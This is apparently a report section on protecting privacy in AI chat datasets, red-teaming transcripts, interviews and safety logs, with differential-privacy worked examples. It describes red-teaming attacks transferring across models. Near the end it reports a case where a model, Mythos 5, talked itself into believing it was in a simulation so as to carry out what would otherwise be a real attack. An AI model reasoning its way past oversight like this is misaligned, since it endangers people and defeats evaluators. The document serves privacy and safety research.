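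Random sampling would leave out nearly all the invented users, so Anthropic would deliberately add their conversations to the sample. It would then multiply the share of secrets that leaked by the chance that random sampling would have selected those conversations. The usual reviewers would check the descriptions without knowing about the test. Nobody outside the test would see the results, since the planted conversations might also expose real users.

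Anthropic would also run a differentially private system on the same conversations, with ε = 1 covering everything each person wrote. The Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers would try to answer their original questions from each set of results, without being told which system had produced it.

If well-informed attackers with a million conversations recovered almost no secrets before the correction for sampling, Anthropic would have good grounds for expanding the programme with its present safeguards. If they recovered many, most of the protection would be coming from sampling, and studies of small groups would need either differential privacy or much stricter access. It matters just as much whether the researchers would reach the same conclusions from the noisy results. If they did, Anthropic would have little reason to publish the results without noise.

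## Protecting alignment datasets and red-teaming logs

Researchers who want to read real conversations with chatbots mostly use collections that anyone can download. AI developers also hold transcripts in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, interviews about how people use AI, and logs that staff search for signs of crime. This material is hard to protect because safety work often depends on reading it word for word.

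### Conversations anyone can download

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 language models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who agreed to have them published in return for free use of ChatGPT. The newer *sharetrawl* contains chats that people made public themselves through the "share" links of ChatGPT, Grok and similar services.

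| Collection | Conversations | How people agreed | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | By accepting the website's terms of use | 5% of conversations |
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million | Through a consent form and a second confirmation | 10% of users' messages |
| sharetrawl | 244,484 | Nobody asked them; they had posted a public link | 6% of conversations |

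Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details before releasing the conversations. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a different detector on 5,000 of the English conversations and still found personal details in more than 70%. That figure overstates the danger, because the detector also counted organisations and characters in stories, but it did find a real passport number. Almost 15% of the conversations also touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which software that looks for names will usually miss.

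Some chats expose people who never consented to sharing their information. A teacher who asks for help with a reference letter may paste in a student's name and marks, and someone drafting a reply may include the other person's email. Chats can also expose the users themselves. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a single exchange about mental health exposed 33–41% of a user's personal profile on average, depending on how strictly the researchers measured exposure.

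Conversations become more revealing when someone can link them. WildChat includes a hash (a scrambled version) of each user's IP address, along with browser and language settings, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use these to connect one person's chats. If patient 6 polishes her CV in one chat and describes her dizzy spells in another, the CV identifies her and the hash connects her to the illness. Hashing gives little protection unless the publisher adds a secret value to each address first, because an attacker can hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for a match. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also linked chats that seemed to come from one person using several addresses.

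The text alone can also link chats. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model provider could recognise its own customers when they wrote through an anonymising service. They converted each conversation into an embedding and matched it to the nearest one from a known user. This correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users, and for 50–75% of programmers in a collection of coding sessions. At the same setting, the attack wrongly matched 10% of people who weren't among the known users. In a pool of 1,000 known WildChat users and 1,000 strangers, it would therefore identify at most about 100 known users and wrongly match 100 strangers.

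Rewriting the text made almost no difference. The attack did not use an agent, which could check each proposed match by reading both conversations. The 50–75% figure comes from only about 30 people, but it suggests that people who write often about the same work are much easier to recognise.

An agent may not need to link records to find the author of a chat in *sharetrawl*, because the collection lists each chat's public link and, where known, the post, code file or forum thread where the maintainers found it. The agent could start by opening that source.

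### Transcripts of people trying to break a model

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make Anthropic's early AI assistants behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices, called preference data, to train a model that scores how harmless an answer is. Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 of the attacks so that others could study them and build filters for harmful text.

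About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each. Preference data can be even more concentrated. Zheng and colleagues count 143 people behind the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, an average of nearly 2,400 each. With that much text from one person, an attacker could group the transcripts by author and combine small details across them.

A worker who typed racist abuse for a red-teaming task could look like a racist to an employer who found the transcript. Expert testers may face greater risks. If a chemist tests whether a model will help with nerve agents, the log shows what the chemist knows, which could interest a criminal looking for expertise.

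Red-teaming logs also endanger people who have nothing to do with the test, because they can contain working ways around a model's safeguards. Privacy methods don't reduce this risk. An attack still works after software removes the tester's name or rewrites their style. Even a differentially private summary could reveal it. If 40 out of 60 testers used the same attack, the summary could describe it at a small ε, since the description wouldn't depend on any one of them.

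Fixing the model that the testers attacked doesn't make the log safe either. Zheng and colleagues took 50 successful or attempted attacks from conversations with ten models and tested them on six. The attacks worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 74% of the time on the weakest model.

A publisher therefore has to judge both whether readers could identify the tester who wrote each transcript and whether they could use its contents to cause harm. Removing the dangerous passages does not remove biographical details about the tester, or vice versa.

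### What interview participants agreed to

Anthropic published its 1,250 interviews with the participants' consent, but the five re-identification studies raised the question of what the participants had consented to. Li notes that the interviewer told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic and suggested that it take the data down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the consent in the notes that accompany the data, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

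Anthropic has also used the same tool to interview Claude users. Its terms for sessions in December 2025 differ considerably from those for sessions from 23 March 2026.

| | December 2025 | From 23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the responses | Anthropic staff who need to | Also selected outside researchers and journalists, subject to the participant's choices |
| What Anthropic may publish | Its research results | Summaries and individual responses without names, subject to the same choices |
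| Link to the account | Staff review responses without the user ID | Anthropic collects account data with the responses, and may combine them with summaries of the person's Claude use |
| Storage | Up to five years | No fixed period in the study terms, which refer to the general privacy policy |

The newer terms are more open about what may happen to an interview and give participants some say over it, but they also allow wider sharing. They let Anthropic share "Study Participation Data", its term for everything it collects in a study, including account data, with outside researchers or journalists. Anthropic may well remove the account data first, but the terms don't require it.

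The weak point of a consent form is its promise to remove identifying details, because an agent may still be able to name the speaker. Participants are also poor judges of what their words reveal, as Wang and Feamster found with short texts. A better form would tell people that someone may work out who they are, that this will probably get easier, and that a published transcript can't be taken back. Li points out that some scientists will become identifiable only when they publish the papers they described.

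### Logs that must stay linked to accounts

To stop a criminal, a developer has to know which account to close. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes groups that misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company runs a separate version of its insight system for safety work. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results, which they can trace back to individual accounts.

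Differential privacy can't protect users from a monitoring system, because the system's purpose is to find out what one person did. If the system satisfied ε = 1 for each account and wrongly flagged one innocent account in 10,000, it could flag a criminal's account with a probability of at most 2.7 in 10,000, which is too low to be useful.

k-anonymity fails for the same reason, since a list of ten accounts that includes one criminal doesn't justify closing any of them. Contextual integrity offers more guidance. Users may accept that trained staff will read a flagged conversation to prevent an attack, but not that the same conversation will go to an advertising team or a university. The protection has to come from limits on who can look, for what purpose and for how long.

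### Sixty testers and a privacy budget

Suppose 60 testers attack a model and the developer wants to publish how many succeeded at a particular task, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 that covers everything each tester did. As with the hospital's cancer count, the developer adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1, which falls between −3 and 3 95% of the time.

If the developer publishes 20 counts and each tester can affect all of them, each count gets a budget of 0.05, so its noise is 20 times larger.

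| True count | Published figure, one count | Published figure, 20 counts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 to 43 | −20 to 100 |
| 2 | −1 to 5 | −58 to 62 |

The ranges cover 95% of outcomes. With a single count, a figure of 40 is still usable, but the developer can't tell 2 from 0. With 20 counts, neither figure is usable because the error is as large as the whole team. The tighter "advanced" bound on repeated releases doesn't help with so few counts.

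This is a serious limitation for red-teaming, where a dangerous weakness that two people found may matter more than a minor one that 40 people found. A larger team helps if its testers find the weakness at the same rate, since 3,000 testers would produce a count of about 100 with the same noise of ±3. It doesn't help with an attack that only one person will ever think of.

Counting attacks is even harder than counting testers. In the data from Ganguli and colleagues, the most prolific workers each contributed more than 600 attacks, so noise that hides one of these workers at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of nearly 900. Counting at most 30 attacks per person would cut the standard deviation to about 42 but discard more than three-quarters of the attacks.

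Developers should probably publish exact counts of a model's failures, which reveal little about any tester, and add noise only to statistics about the testers. Ganguli and colleagues published a survey of 115 of their workers that listed one non-binary person and two people over 64. They had collected the answers anonymously and couldn't link them to the attacks, but a colleague who knew who had taken part might still recognise someone. With a total ε of 1 across the survey's six questions, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 8.5. That would hide the one non-binary person. Readers could still see that the workers were much more likely than the general population to have degrees (66% against 33%), but not whether white people were slightly over-represented.

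Differential privacy can't protect a red-teaming transcript that is published verbatim. The transcript wouldn't exist without the tester who wrote it, so publishing it breaks the guarantee at any finite ε. Rewriting it until it no longer depended on that tester would usually remove the attack that made it worth reading.

### Ways to share the text

Since noise doesn't work for transcripts, data holders mostly control who can read them. Some ask readers to accept conditions before downloading. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), the licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids users from trying to identify people, infer sensitive facts about them or pass the data on. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* set similar conditions and approve each request by hand, but they can't see what anyone does with a copy, and the *sharetrawl* page recorded 626 downloads in a month. Approval is more useful for limiting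 the spread of harmful content than for protecting privacy, because it can keep out people who have no research purpose.

A secure research environment like those that statistics offices run could also hold transcripts, but it would have to block web search. Blocking search isn't enough, because some of the models Wen and Li tested could name speakers without it. Staff would also have to choose which models researchers may run inside, and researchers could still remember a striking detail and look it up at home.

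Companies rarely offer such access to chat logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed Microsoft Bing Copilot logs that its researchers couldn't release, so they repeated the analysis on a later version of WildChat for others to check. This substitute was imperfect because its daily traffic had huge unexplained spikes, and the researchers counted each hashed address as one user, which they warned was unreliable.

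Alternatively, the company can run the researchers' questions itself, as Anthropic did for Stanford, Oxford and METR. This protects users well, but the researchers can't check the answers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because its wording had probably misled the model. It also warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always find one. Researchers who could read even a few hundred conversations would spot such errors quickly.

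Synthetic prompts suit red-teaming better than they suit medicine. A filter for harmful requests needs examples of how an attack works, and a model can write these from a description of the method, without access to any tester's words. Prompts built from real people's details can still allow re-identification, as Wen and Li's artificial interviews showed, even though human judges told those interviews from real ones only 49% of the time. Invented prompts also can't show what people actually ask. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* include harmful chats because they think older collections, which often lack them, make it hard to test monitoring systems on real use.

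Participants can also agree to be identifiable. This works best for people who would be happy to be named, and it excludes those with the most to lose from being identified. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report by the US non-profit CDT, recommends tools that let users donate their own conversations to researchers. Donation makes the choice explicit, but a donor can't consent for a friend whose messages appear in the chat.

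Researchers should sometimes withhold data even when participants have agreed to its release. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes a study whose participants had agreed to share their dialogues after anonymisation. The researchers could replace an address with a placeholder, but they saw no reliable way to mask a remark about becoming an assistant professor in 2018. They released their software and questionnaires but not the dialogues.

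Deletion dates limit the harm from leaks and future agents, but only for copies that the holder controls. On request, the maintainers of *sharetrawl* delete a chat from the next weekly release, erase the earlier versions, and require users to delete it when notified. WildChat's creators also redact data on request. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* supports this by releasing data that readers must recombine with the official WildChat files, so a deletion there carries over to anyone who downloads the files again, though people who kept an old copy still have the chat.

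### What evaluators and regulators need to read

Deleting logs early can also destroy evidence of a safety failure. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that had lasted eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people with access to its human feedback platforms had used models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of suspicious messages, so the company had to go back to the raw transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost those from about eight of the eleven months.

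The review exposed relatively few conversations to human readers. A Claude model read every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

However, Anthropic said that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, any given malicious transcript had only an 8% chance of being in the sample. To investigate properly, a reviewer would need to see more transcripts and know which tester wrote each. This would be impossible if the developer had permanently deleted testers' identities to protect them. A developer can instead replace names with codes and store the key separately,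 so that a reviewer with a good reason can ask for it.

Outside reviewers usually see less than the company's staff. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its opinion of the version it first received alongside a review of the expected changes, so readers can see the effect of its criticism. But a reviewer who relies on the company's report may not learn about a problem the company has missed. The February report didn't discuss the human feedback platforms as a source of risk.

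Usage statistics raise the same difficulty. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says of companies' reporting that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

Lawmakers have also asked for more. In a letter to Anthropic about incidents during its safety tests, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. A count of incidents would have left out how, in one of them, Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack unless it was in a simulation, then convinced itself that it was in one.

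Transcripts of this kind consist mostly of a model's own words and contain few user secrets, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold them. A stronger reason is that they may show readers how to carry out an attack. Evaluators could read them on the developer's premises and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. For user conversations, evaluators could run their own model over the logs inside the developer's systems and read only what it flags, plus a random sample to check what it missed. Users would lose some privacy to the evaluators, but the raw text would stay on the developer's systems.

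### Matching the protection to the data

| Data | Main risk | Method that still holds | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat collections | Someone links a person's chats and names the person | Supervised access to the text, with no downloads | Anyone's ability to check the research |
| Preference data | An attacker groups one rater's many texts | Newly written prompts, and ratings without rater codes | Study of how raters differ |
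| Red-teaming logs, risk to the tester | A reader works out who wrote an attack | Coded names with a separate key, and restricted access | Open study of the original wording |
| Red-teaming logs, risk to the public | A reader reuses the attack | Restricted access; no privacy method helps | Quick sharing of warnings and defences |
| Interviews | An agent identifies the speaker from life details | Supervised access, or informed consent to being identifiable | Open data, or the people who would speak only in confidence |
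| Account-linked safety logs | Staff or intruders read private conversations | Few authorised readers, a stated purpose and a deletion date | Users' anonymity towards the company, and older evidence |
| Counts drawn from any of these | A small count reveals one person | Differential privacy for each person | Rare findings |
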